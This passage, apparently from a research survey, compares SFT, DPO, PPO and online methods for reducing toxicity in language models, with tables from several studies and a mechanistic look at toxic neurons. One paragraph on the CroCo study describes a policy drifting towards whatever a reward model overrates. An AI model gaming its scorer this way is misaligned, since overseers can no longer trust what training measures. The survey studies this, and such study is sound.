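The first step works very well. By the third, C has almost no probability left, yet B has fallen from 0.31 to 0.18, because each option gains in proportion to the probability it already has. *Gradient-Gated DPO* calls this the squeezing effect and says it arises when training keeps suppressing completions that are already very unlikely. In this example, the option that gains the most is a friendly apology. A real model repeats the process at every token over a vocabulary of many thousands, and the loss doesn't require the tokens that gain the most to form a sentence.

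DPO has two protections that Klein and Nabi's toxic-only training lacked. It gives a pair less weight as the model learns to rank that pair correctly, and probability removed from the toxic completion can shift to the benign one. Their experiment therefore supports using toxic text only together with benign text.

The ranking of the methods that did use toxic text is less certain. Klein and Nabi were promoting their own method, and they report a grid search for its settings but describe no comparable search for PPO and DPO, for which they used standard library implementations. The results also varied widely between training runs. If the ± figures are standard deviations over five runs, the gap between PPO and DPO is about three standard errors, and the gap between DPO and the new method is about two. DPO's similarity score of 0.32 is also close to 0.3, the level below which Klein and Nabi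 suspect degenerate text, so some of its low toxicity may come from continuations that no longer relate to the prompt. SimPO, which also trains on pairs, barely improved on the untrained model, so including toxic text doesn't guarantee success. These doubts don't affect the main contrast, because a rise from 33% to 65% is far larger than the variation between runs and doesn't depend on how well PPO or DPO was tuned.

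### Separate prompts and answers

The rise to 65% may still overstate the danger for a developer of a chat model. Klein and Nabi trained on single sentences, each in one voice, and then asked the model to continue a toxic statement. In chat data the speaker changes, and if the loss is computed only on the assistant's turn, a calm reply to an abusive message gives the model a direct example of not copying its input.

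But the prompt-and-answer format alone does not protect a model. Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned six small chat models on Dolly, a dataset of 15,000 ordinary instructions with harmless answers, and toxicity rose in five of them. In the worst case, Gemma-2B, it rose from 1.1% to 8.8%. Dolly was not designed for detoxification or to include abusive messages. The control condition of Neplenbroek and colleagues also paired prompts with answers, but the prompts were encyclopedia text rather than abusive messages.

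Cheruvu and colleagues came closer to what a chat developer would do, because their benign replies answered toxic messages. Training on those replies evidently helped, and adding the paired toxic replies seemed to help further. But DPO came as a second stage, so some of its gain may reflect extra training. A cleaner test would train one copy of a chat model on calm answers to abusive messages, train another on the same answers paired with abusive ones, and tune the learning rate separately for each.

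*Adversarial DPO* (2024) argues for training dialogue models on toxic examples and proposes a way to generate them. SFT first trains the model on normal conversations and on toxic ones that carry a special marker, so that it writes toxic replies when given the marker. A second stage trains the model towards preferred replies and away from both ordinary rejected replies and these toxic ones. Because the model generated the toxic replies itself, they resemble what it might actually produce, unlike the abusive text that GPT-2 was steered to write.

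### Toxic text that the model does not imitate

The first stage of that procedure trains the model to imitate toxic text, which is risky without a reliable switch. *Two to Tango* (2026), which covers harmful answers in general, advises against ever using them as ordinary training targets. If they are used to update the model at all, the gradient should push it away from them, as DPO does with rejected answers. Otherwise, they should be used only to train a detector or test the finished model.

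Adding a warning to a toxic example does not make it safe to train on. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) found that models trained on bad examples with labels such as "DO NOT USE" learned to produce the bad examples. The SFT loss raises the probability of every token it covers, including those that follow a warning. Neither prompting nor steering the trained model corrected the problem, and the fix that worked required access to training. The markers that Korbak and colleagues used avoid this problem because the developer always supplies the "good" marker after training, so the model never has to treat a label as a prohibition.

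Toxic text can also help during pretraining. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that adding it to the pretraining data of models with 1 billion parameters made later detoxification by SFT and DPO more effective, even though neither used data aimed at toxicity. Perhaps a model that represents abuse clearly is easier to train not to produce it. By contrast, Shao and colleagues regard toxic training data as the source of the problem and want to rewrite it. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Shao and colleagues, like Lu and colleagues, rely on a model trained on hate speech to produce their benign training text.

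SFT can even contain a hidden penalty without any toxic dataset. In the toy model, SFT on the model's own filtered replies started in the same direction as PPO, and the reason applies to real models too. Because the probabilities always sum to one, their gradients sum to zero, and the benign and toxic parts must balance:

Σ_benign π(y | x) × ∇ ln π(y | x) = − Σ_toxic π(y | x) × ∇ ln π(y | x)

Apart from a positive factor, the left side is the average SFT update on the model's own completions after a scorer has removed the toxic ones. The right side is an update that makes those toxic completions less likely. So for the first step, discarding the model's own toxic completions has the same effect as training against them. The equality fails when the benign text comes from news commenters, GPT-2 or Vicuna, because the toxic text removed from such a dataset is not what the model would have generated.

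## Does the model need to learn from its own completions?

PPO trains a model on completions it has just written. SFT and standard DPO use a fixed dataset, whose completions may come from people, another model or an earlier copy of the same model. Researchers call completions on-policy if the current version of the model wrote them. Advocates of online training want new on-policy completions throughout training, because a fixed dataset does not reflect how the model changes as it learns. Advocates of offline training reply that abuse is easy to recognise, so one good dataset should be enough.

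### The argument over fresh samples

The first argument for online training is that text from other sources can differ from what the model would write. Training a model against an insult helps most if the model might write that insult. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) compared a model's own responses with those in an offline preference dataset and found that they fell into separate clusters.

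A dataset that matches the model's completions at the start of training can stop matching them as the model changes. For example, the toy model could have a fourth completion, D, a sarcastic put-down that has a probability of 1% and appears in no preference pair. In a real model, whose completions share parameters, DPO on the apology A and the insult C might also raise D to 10%, and nothing in the loss would push it back down. In an online run, a batch of 256 completions of such prompts would then contain about 26 put-downs. The scorer would give them low scores, and the next update would make them less likely.

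In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) formalised this argument. They proved that any policy PPO can reach with a reward model trained on a set of preferences also minimises the DPO loss on those preferences, but that PPO can't reach every policy that minimises that loss. In their counterexample, the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the only preference pair ranks the first response above the second. Any policy that never writes the second response minimises the DPO loss, even one that writes the third 90% of the time. PPO can't reach that policy, because the KL penalty for writing something the reference model never writes is infinite.

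The proof identifies which policies minimise the loss but doesn't establish which one training finds, and a real reference model gives every text some probability. Still, in a small experiment with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The learned reward model also overrated such responses, but PPO's KL penalty limited their probability. PPO computes that penalty on samples from the current policy, so these samples help to limit drift as well as to find insults.

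The toy model also supports the view that a fixed dataset is enough. If a developer samples a model's replies once and deletes the insults, a model that copied the rest exactly would never insult anyone, and a second round of sampling would add nothing. Most chat models already give civil replies most of the time, whereas in mathematics a model may have to discover solutions it has hardly ever written. A fixed dataset can also include abuse that the model writes once in a thousand completions, which an online run would seldom sample. The weak point of this argument is that real training copies its examples imperfectly and the scorer that filters them makes mistakes.

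### Offline and online training on toxicity prompts

The most direct recent test is in *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026). Before fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small chat model, the researchers had it respond to 85,000 training prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the responses with Perspective. The offline data therefore came from the model itself. SFT used the least toxic quarter of the responses. For DPO, they sampled five responses to each prompt and paired those whose toxicity scores differed most. They also tested KTO, which learns from single responses labelled good or bad.

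Their own method is a form of SFT that keeps the graded scores. It puts a written goal before each prompt, such as "Generate a response with a non-toxicity score greater than 0.85", and trains the model to produce a response that meets it. A response counts as an example for every threshold it exceeds, though the researchers discard thresholds below the median score. After training, they always give the model the highest threshold. An older version sorts responses into five score bands and marks each band with a special token.

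For the test, each model generated five responses to each of 5,000 non-toxic prompts, and Perspective was again used to score them. Quark, in the table, is an online method related to the older version.

| Training | Online? | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 0.105 | 1.8% | 12.9 hours |
| Quark | Yes | 0.109 | 1.5% | 11.1 hours |
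| Goals in words | No | 0.115 | 1.9% | 8.0 hours |
| Score bands | No | 0.134 | 2.7% | not given |
| SFT | No | 0.139 | 3.2% | 7.8 hours |

DPO and KTO also did worse than the method that states goals in words, and therefore worse than PPO. DPO's training pairs may have hurt its performance, since many of them probably contained two harmless responses.

Online training did best, but by a small margin. SFT left about 160 of the 5,000 prompts with at least one toxic response among the five, and PPO left about 90. The goal-conditioned method left about 95. Its gap from PPO was about 0.1 percentage points, less than the 0.3 points by which its toxicity probability varied between training runs, so on this measure it matched PPO without any new samples. The prompts were also non-toxic, which gives a chat model few faults to correct, so the result is weak evidence of how the methods would compare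 when a user is abusive.

Li, Dong and colleagues explain SFT's weaker result with a simple bound. Let r̄ be the average quality of the selected examples, J the average quality of what the trained model writes for the same prompts, and ε the KL divergence between the two distributions:

|J − r̄| ≤ (r_max − r_min) × √(ε/2)

If quality runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.02, the model's average lies within 0.1 of the examples' average. The more closely SFT copies the examples, the closer the model's average quality comes to theirs, and nothing in the training pushes it higher. An online method can sample from the improved model, select the best completions and raise the average again. The bound applies only to the training prompts, and the researchers present it as a tendency, not a limit on what SFT can do on other prompts.

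Li, Dong and colleagues found that SFT was highly sensitive to the cut-off for selecting responses when they varied the selected share from the top 60% to the top 10%. A strict cut-off gives cleaner examples but fewer of them. Their own method did better than SFT at every setting, but it has a cut-off too. When they kept the thresholds below the median, its expected maximum toxicity rose from 0.115 to 0.156, which is worse than SFT.

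### PPO and DPO trained on the same preferences

Outside toxicity, the debate over online training began largely as a comparison of PPO and DPO. Xu and colleagues compared them on SafeRLHF, a dataset in which people judged pairs of replies for helpfulness and safety. The preferred reply was the safer one, or the more helpful one if both were safe. Safety here means not giving harmful answers, which is closer to refusing dangerous requests than to avoiding abuse. The base model was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The models that graded the results were not used in training, and helpfulness scores are relative to a model released with the dataset.

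| Training | Safety rate | Relative helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on general instructions | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| The same, then DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| SFT on safe replies added before DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Pairs with two unsafe replies also removed | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| Pairs with two safe replies also removed | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO on the model's own replies, one round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| DPO on the model's own replies, two rounds | 99.7% | −3.27 |
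| PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |

Most of plain DPO's deficit in safety disappeared without any online training. An SFT stage on safe replies and stricter selection of pairs raised its safety rate from 55.4% to 95.8%. The last filter removed pairs in which both replies were safe, which reduced helpfulness because the model learned helpfulness from those pairs. In a two-round version, the model wrote new replies in each round, a learned reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the result. This version matched PPO's safety rate but not its helpfulness.

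Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran a broader comparison with Tülu 2, an open chat model with 13 billion parameters. They trained it with DPO on five preference datasets, then trained reward models on the same pairs and used them for PPO. PPO's safety score was on average 2.3 points higher than DPO's across the datasets. The score combines ToxiGen with XSTest, a test that includes harmless questions a model might wrongly refuse. The model scored 91.8 before training with either method.

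| Preference data | Safety after DPO | Safety after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Nectar | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 91.9 | 91.8 |

PPO's whole advantage comes from the data from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers vote on chatbots' replies. Without that data, DPO is ahead by 0.2 points. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the volunteers tended to prefer more toxic replies. Both methods made the model less safe on this data, but PPO reduced safety less. That could be useful to a developer who doesn't trust the preference labels, but it isn't evidence that PPO removes more toxicity when the labels are good. DPO did better than PPO in Klein and Nabi's toxicity test.

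None of these comparisons can show why one method wins, because replacing DPO with PPO changes three things at once: the model trains on completions it has just generated, a scorer rates them during training, and the loss is different. Other experiments change fewer of these at a time.

### Fresh samples under the same loss

Online DPO keeps the DPO loss but replaces the fixed pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, sets out the procedure:

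1. The current model writes several responses to each prompt.
2. A reward model scores them.
3. The highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one.
4. The software applies the DPO loss to these pairs and returns to step 1.

The method needs a reward model, which standard DPO does not, but it doesn't need PPO's value model.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used this procedure to measure the effect of freshness alone. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied how often the copy of the model that writes the responses received the latest parameters. In offline DPO, that copy was never updated, so the data came from the right model but went out of date. A program checked the answers in the mathematics runs, and a general reward model scored the responses in the runs on ordinary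 user requests. AlpacaEval measures the share of comparisons that a model wins, here judged by GPT-4.

| Training | Writer updated | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | Every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | Every step | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Fresh responses helped in both tasks, and the difference on user requests was very large. But the responses didn't have to come from the latest version of the model. In mathematics, when the model generating the responses was updated only every 100 steps, the result was 58.9%, as good as with updates at every step. A developer could therefore generate completions in large batches and still get most of the benefit. Neither task measured toxicity or safety.

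In Xu and colleagues' safety experiments, one round of DPO on the model's own replies gave a safety rate of 86.7%, and a second round on fresh replies raised it to 99.7%. The second round also added more training and used a newer reference model, so the fresh replies may not account for the whole gain.

For toxicity, the closest comparison in Li, Dong and colleagues' results is between Quark and the offline method with score bands. Both use the same kind of loss and the same kind of marker, but only Quark keeps sampling new responses during training. Its toxicity probability was 1.5%, against 2.7% for the offline method. Quark also trains on more scored responses, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of newer responses from that of additional ones.

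One recent result favours fixed data over fresh samples. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, used the same reward model to label data for offline and online DPO. The offline version improved by about 0.6 points within 200 steps and stayed there, while the online version stayed within 0.2 points of its starting score. *CroCo* attributes this to a feedback loop: when a reward model scores each new version of the policy, the policy can move towards whatever the reward model overrates. Labels fixed in advance limit this drift. The explanation assumes a reward model separate from the policy, but that can't be sufficient, because Lanchantin and colleagues also used a separate reward model on user requests and got the opposite result. The risk is still relevant to toxicity classifiers, which are also separate from the policy and have known blind spots.

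The best source of data may also change during training. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) reports that DPO needs different kinds of responses at different stages. Some earlier projects trained on the model's own responses from the start, while others began with responses from other sources. Beginning with other sources makes sense for detoxification, because a polite model produces few insults to learn from. In their mathematics runs, Lanchantin and colleagues skipped any prompt whose answers were all right or all wrong. Under the same rule, a detoxification run would skip every prompt for which the model produced no insults, so it would skip more prompts as the model became less toxic.

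### The scorer

A fresh completion must be scored before it can be used for training, so the effect of the scorer is hard to separate from that of fresh samples. Ivison and colleagues came closest by keeping PPO and its prompts fixed and changing only the reward model, from one with 13 billion parameters to one with 70 billion, trained on the same preferences. The larger model was clearly better at scoring responses. It got 73.6 on RewardBench, a test of reward models, compared with 61.0 for the smaller one. When each was used to pick the best of 16 responses, performance improved by 10.3 points with the larger model and 5.8 with the smaller.

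The larger reward model barely improved the trained policy. The policy's safety score rose from 91.8 with the smaller reward model to 91.9 with the larger, and its average over all tests rose from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because of higher mathematics scores. The starting model already scored 91.8 on safety, which left little room for improvement. A general reward model also scores many qualities besides civility, so the experiment can't show how much a better toxicity classifier would help.

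### The loss

Lanchantin and colleagues' online DPO and GRPO runs both used fresh responses and a scorer, so they differed mainly in their loss functions. The two methods performed about equally well in mathematics. On user requests, which one did better depended on the test and the judge. Online DPO led on AlpacaEval, but GRPO scored higher on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, when GPT-4o was the judge (54.3 against 50.4).

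Xu and colleagues found a much larger difference in programming. On a set of competition problems, where test cases gave both methods nearly perfect feedback, PPO solved 22.4%, the SFT model 15.2% and DPO with repeated sampling 3.2%. However, their DPO refreshed its data only between rounds, and they had tuned PPO carefully. Poorly tuned PPO could easily have lost the comparison. On the easiest problems of another programming test, a basic version of PPO cut the SFT model's success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages, enlarging the batch and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4%.

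*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) is the best test of how the loss affects toxicity itself. It combines online sampling with supervised training. The model writes completions, Perspective scores them, and the software adds them to a growing pool. The software then sorts the pool into five equal bands by score and trains the model on every completion, labelled with its band's marker, much as Korbak and colleagues did with good and bad markers. A KL penalty limits how far the model moves from the original. Each new round of sampling uses the marker for the least toxic band.

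Lu, Welleck and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large with Quark and with their own version of PPO, and tested both on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and on prompts for short stories:

| | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Toxicity probability on story prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.527 | 52.0% | 61.0% | 11.3 |
| PPO | 0.218 | 4.4% | 4.8% | 14.3 |
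| Quark | 0.196 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 12.5 |

The scores for the untrained model come from an earlier paper and may have been produced by a different version of Perspective, but the scores for the two trained models can be compared with each other. Quark, which has no value model, no clipping and no term that lowers the probability of toxic text, did slightly better than PPO. Four years later, on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, PPO had the lower expected maximum toxicity and Quark the lower toxicity probability, both by small margins. When human raters compared pairs of GPT-2 completions on the RealToxicityPrompts test, they judged Quark's completion less toxic in 12% of pairs and PPO's less toxic in another 12%.

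## Do the training data matter more than the method?

Neplenbroek and colleagues got opposite results from SFT and DPO on the same benign completions, so the method can matter. But most studies give each method its own data, so the published rankings may largely reflect the differences in data.

In Ivison and colleagues' comparison of PPO and DPO, the choice of preference dataset affected safety more than the choice of method did. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) reports a similar pattern for general quality. Models trained with SFT on a carefully designed data mixture did better than models trained on two established mixtures, and they still did better after DPO.

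### Training on general preferences

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested how training on general preference data affects toxicity. Their base models were Llama-7B and three Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used about 100,000 examples from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset designed to make assistants helpful and harmless, in which each conversation has a preferred and a rejected reply.

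The researchers first ran SFT on the preferred replies, then trained one copy of the resulting model with PPO and another with DPO. PPO's reward came from a 6-billion-parameter model trained on the same pairs, so the reward reflected general preference, whereas Faal and colleagues had rewarded low toxicity directly. The reward model picked the preferred reply in 69% of held-out pairs.

Each model generated five completions of up to 50 tokens for about 1,200 challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and Perspective scored them. Expected maximum toxicity rose slightly after SFT and fell again after PPO or DPO. The net change was negligible, varied between models and was probably within the margin of error. The pattern was the same on non-toxic prompts and when the system prompt encouraged rude language.

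Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju attribute this to toxicity in the training data. Perspective scored 5.7% of the preferred replies above 0.5, so SFT trained the models to imitate some toxic text. The share was 8.6% among the rejected replies, so the second stage pushed the models slightly away from toxicity, but not always enough to outweigh the effect of SFT.

These pairs could teach a model little about abuse. At most 5.7% + 8.6% = 14.3% of them contain a toxic reply, assuming no pair contains two, so at least 85.7% consist of two benign replies. Pairs that favour a benign reply over a toxic one outnumber the reverse by only 8.6 − 5.7 = 2.9 in every 100. By contrast, nearly all the steered Wikipedia pairs that Neplenbroek and colleagues used are meant to favour the benign text.

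Some of the toxic preferred replies are there because they were helpful. In one example, a user asks for bad words, and the preferred reply lists some. To find the examples that influenced the models most, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju estimated how the loss on a test example z′ would change if a training example z had more weight:

influence(z, z′) = −∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the loss and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, which the researchers approximated because it is too large to compute. They rescaled the estimates to lie between −1 and 1, with positive values for examples that contributed to the observed change. For toxicity, the averages in the two largest models ranged from −0.009 to 0.028. The researchers say that such small averages usually mean that a few examples caused most of the change. If so, removing those examples might prevent most of it, but confirming this would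 require retraining without them.

Weak training might also explain the small effect. The learning rate for the two largest models was 2 × 10⁻⁸, a fiftieth of the rate used for the smallest model in SFT and DPO. However, the same training raised the models' rate of agreement with stereotyped statements from under 40% to over 80%, mostly during SFT. The models clearly learned from the data, which makes it more likely that the data contained little information about toxicity.

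### Why the first version ranked the methods differently

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in the first version of *More RLHF, More Trust?*, had reached a different conclusion, that DPO reduced toxicity while SFT and PPO made it worse as models grew. The table gives average Perspective scores on the toxic prompts, with a system prompt that told the model to respect human morals:

| Pythia model | Before | SFT | PPO | DPO |
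|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.214 | 0.208 | 0.062 | 0.160 |
| 160 million | 0.290 | 0.312 | 0.251 | 0.207 |
| 410 million | 0.371 | 0.366 | 0.373 | 0.248 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.388 | 0.408 | 0.465 | 0.324 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.413 | 0.436 | 0.454 | 0.402 |

PPO was the best method for the smallest model and the worst for the two largest. Only DPO lowered toxicity in those two, and by less than 3% in the largest.

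The first version compared SFT, PPO and DPO as three alternatives, and its formula for DPO left out the reference model. The final version used the standard formula and started PPO and DPO from the same SFT model. If DPO skipped the SFT stage in the first version, it also avoided the rise in toxicity that SFT caused, which could account for some of DPO's lead. The final version also dropped the models below 1 billion parameters, added Llama-7B and reported the variation over five runs.

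The final version is the one to cite because it compares PPO and DPO from a common starting point, which is fairer, and covers two model families. A claim that only DPO reduces toxicity on general preference data relies on results that the researchers have since replaced. But the revision counts against the strongest form of the data argument. Both versions used HH-RLHF, yet only one produced a clear ranking, so details of the training procedure can matter even when the source of the data stays the same.

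Toxic training data explains only part of the early results. If SFT simply moved a model towards the toxicity of its data, the largest Pythia model's score on toxic prompts should have fallen from 0.413 towards 0.13, the average toxicity score of the preferred replies. It rose to 0.436 instead. On non-toxic prompts, the model's score rose from 0.087 to 0.092, as the explanation predicts. Conversations with an assistant may have taught the model too little about how to continue an abusive half-sentence from the web.

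### Harmless data that make a chat model more toxic

The average toxicity of a dataset is an even poorer guide to the fine-tuned model's toxicity when the starting model already rarely produces toxic text. Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned six chat models on the harmless Dolly instructions, training only adapters for one pass through the data on a single modest graphics processor. Each model then wrote its most probable continuation of 2,400 prompts, most of them from RealToxicityPrompts and the rest about race, gender, age and religion. The table shows the toxicity rates, with the base models for comparison except for the Phi models, whose base versions Microsoft has not released.

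| Model | Base model | Chat model | Chat model after Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | – | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | – | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Hawkins and colleagues suggest two possible causes. A model may lose the effects of its safety training, in which case its toxicity should return towards that of the base model. Or it may pick up patterns from the new data, in which case different models should end up with similar toxicity rates.

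The results give some support to both explanations. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B came within a percentage point of their base models, which is consistent with forgetting. But Gemma-2B became far more toxic than its base model, and Llama-2-7B stayed well below its own, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation. The six models' rates ranged from 0.6% to 6.3% before the extra training and from 5.8% to 8.8% after it, and this narrower range fits the second explanation. But the base models' rates were also fairly close together, so six models are too few to settle the question.

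In either case, a developer can't assume that clean data will keep a model from producing toxic completions. A dataset free of abuse can also lack examples of how to answer an abusive message. Hawkins and colleagues did not run PPO or DPO on comparable everyday data, so their experiment doesn't establish that SFT is especially prone to this problem.

Hawkins and colleagues also tested models that other people had fine-tuned and published on Hugging Face. One variant of Phi-3-mini had a toxicity rate of 10.0%, compared with 3.5% for the original. Its name suggests that its makers used ORPO, Hong and colleagues' method, which combines SFT with a penalty on rejected replies. If so, the penalty did not prevent a rise in toxicity, perhaps because the rejected replies had little to do with abuse. This evidence is weak, because the researchers could not see the full training details. Data intended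 to stop models refusing requests had inconsistent effects. The toxicity rate rose from 6.3% to 10.0% in an "uncensored" Llama-2, but only from 0.6% to 0.8% in a similar variant of Gemma-2-2B.

### Different data for SFT and DPO

A reader could easily mistake an effect of the data for an effect of the method in Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*. They trained the base version of Gemma-3-1B in two ways and measured the toxicity rate of its responses to toxic comments:

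| Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on 10,000 toxic comments | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| DPO on pairs ranked by a toxicity classifier | 0.23 | 0.11 |

SFT made the model more toxic because the examples were toxic. Wehner and Fritz were studying how to learn from unfiltered text and used ordinary SFT as the baseline they hoped to improve on. For DPO, the model wrote five responses to each comment, and the classifier selected the least toxic as preferred and the most toxic as rejected. The two methods were therefore trained on text by different authors, with opposite aims.

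In the toy model, changing the training data reverses each method's effect on the probability of the insult C. One step of SFT on C raises it from 20% to 46%, whereas a step on the apology A lowered it to 14%. DPO with C preferred to A raises it to 35%, but the original pair lowered it to 10%.

Wehner and Fritz used one random seed and 100 test prompts, and they warn that their results are noisy. With 100 prompts, each change in the table is only about two and a half standard errors. The classifier that ranked the pairs also scored the final responses, which may favour DPO. The experiment is reasonable evidence that DPO on targeted pairs can reduce toxicity in a small base model, but it doesn't compare DPO with SFT.

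### Selecting which completions to learn from

In PPO, the model writes its own training data, but a developer can still choose which completions to use. Hu and colleagues did this in the detoxification run on GPT-Neo-2.7B. The prompts, reward classifier and PPO loss stayed the same as in their standard run. Before each update, the software compared the gradient gᵢ from each completion with a target gradient g*, the direction expected to increase the average reward:

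sᵢ = gᵢ · g*

A completion with a negative score would push the model toward lower expected reward, so the software left it out. Suppose a model has only two parameters and g* is (1, 2). A completion with gradient (2, 0) scores 2 and is kept. One with gradient (1, −1) scores 1 − 2 = −1 and is dropped. The researchers also tried choosing separately for each layer. If the two parameters belonged to different layers, the completion with gradient (1, −1) would still update the first layer, where it scores 1, but not the second, where it scores −2.

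Both versions ended with about a tenth of the toxicity of standard PPO on the main evaluation classifier. The layer-by-layer version also learned fastest, reaching standard PPO's step-80 reward about five times sooner. An older technique that filters completions only once per round fell between these versions and standard PPO. The improvement held on three other classifiers. The main classifier was the Danish one and one of the others had supplied the reward, so the improvement on toxic-bert is a more useful check.

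This is strong evidence that PPO's results depend on which completions it learns from. It is less clear that the data matter more than the method, because choosing completions by their gradients also changes the algorithm. Hu and colleagues describe the procedure as following the reward gradient while using the PPO updates to keep training stable. In one version, the target gradient came from the same batch of completions, so the improvement required no new text. The improvement also depended heavily on the selection rule. When the researchers computed the target gradient from PPO's training loss instead of the expected reward, learning was faster at first, but the advantage had disappeared by the end.

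Their SFT experiments suggest that selection helps most when the training data differ from the test. When a small Llama model was trained on a broad mixture of instructions, choosing half of each batch separately for every layer raised its score on one question-answering test from 4.9% to 48.3%. When the training data already resembled the test, the same procedure raised the score only from 12.7% to 14.0%. Neither test involved toxicity, but general preference data are similarly poorly matched to reducing abuse, so careful selection could help there too.

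### How far a method can be separated from its data

Some studies that keep the data constant find large differences between methods. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), DPO reduced toxicity about eight times as much as GRPO did on the same data. Changing the training goal mattered much less. DPO trained only for emotional awareness still reduced toxicity about 60% as much as DPO trained against toxicity. However, GRPO normally learns from completions that the model generates during training, so the two methods may have seen different text even in this study.

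*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) also credits the method. It reports that a technique in which a model learns from its own outputs kept its lead when the researchers changed the amount of training data and the balance of harmful and benign prompts. But all the datasets were designed for safety training, so the result doesn't show what would happen with largely unrelated data. The study also concerned safety in general, not abusive wording.

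A perfectly fair comparison may be impossible because, as *Fixing It in Post* points out, the training algorithm determines what kind of data it can use. If all three methods start from the same preference pairs, SFT uses only the preferred completions, DPO uses both the preferred and the rejected ones, and PPO uses a reward model trained on the pairs to score completions that the model generates during training. Giving SFT more benign text to make up for the missing completions would make the comparison unequal in a different way.

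Results so far, mostly from models with at most 9 billion parameters, suggest that the data largely determine how much the choice of method can matter. DPO did far better than SFT on the steered pairs, nearly all of which contrast benign with toxic text. Neither DPO nor PPO made much difference on HH-RLHF, where that contrast is rare. The method can also compensate for some faults in the data. DPO reduced the toxicity that remained after Cheruvu and colleagues had cleaned their data with an imperfect classifier, although it was trained on pairs aimed at abuse.

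How much toxicity falls, and often whether it falls at all, depends on the combination of method, data and starting model. A study that ran each method on several datasets, with separate tuning for each combination, could measure how much each factor contributes. Until such a study exists, developers can at least score their preferred and rejected replies for toxicity before training. If the two groups have nearly the same toxicity rate, as in HH-RLHF, switching from DPO to PPO is unlikely to help much. Better pairs or a reward aimed at toxicity would be more promising.

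## What changes inside the model, and does the reduction last?

A toxicity score measures only the text a model writes. Two models can have the same score when one has lost the ability to write abuse and the other has stopped using it. The difference matters because further training may bring back an unused ability. Most of the evidence on how detoxification changes a model internally comes from DPO applied to base models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

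### Layers, internal state and neurons

The language models discussed so far are transformers, which turn each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector, so the vector acts as a running internal state. GPT-2 Medium, a small base model, has 24 layers and a state of 1,024 numbers per token. In each layer, a part called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and another part consists of thousands of neurons.

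A neuron has two vectors of its own. Its key determines when it is active, and its value is what it adds to the state:

activation m = σ(state · key)

new state = state + Σ m × value

The dot is the inner product, which measures how well the state matches the key. The function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and moves negative ones close to zero. Each token's logit is the inner product of the final state and that token's vector, so a neuron whose value points towards the vectors for swear words makes swearing more likely whenever it is active. If it adds 1 to the logit of a swear word, the odds of that word against any unaffected word rise by a factor of about 2.7.

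### Toxic neurons that DPO leaves in place

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues gave the first detailed account of how DPO reduces toxicity. Before any detoxification, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognise toxic comments from GPT-2 Medium's final internal state. It correctly classified 94% of comments held back from training. The probe is a single direction in the space of internal states, and it rates text as more toxic the further the state lies along that direction.

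The researchers then searched the model's 98,304 neurons for values that point in nearly the same direction, and collected the closest 128. One of these neurons promotes "garbage" and "trash" along with several obscenities. Another promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

One test of whether these directions affect the output was to subtract them from the model's final state while it was writing. On the challenging prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, subtracting the probe's direction lowered the average Perspective score from 0.453 to 0.245, and subtracting the value vector of one toxic neuron lowered it to 0.305. DPO on the steered Wikipedia pairs lowered it to 0.208. Each of these changes raised perplexity from 21.7 to a little over 23.

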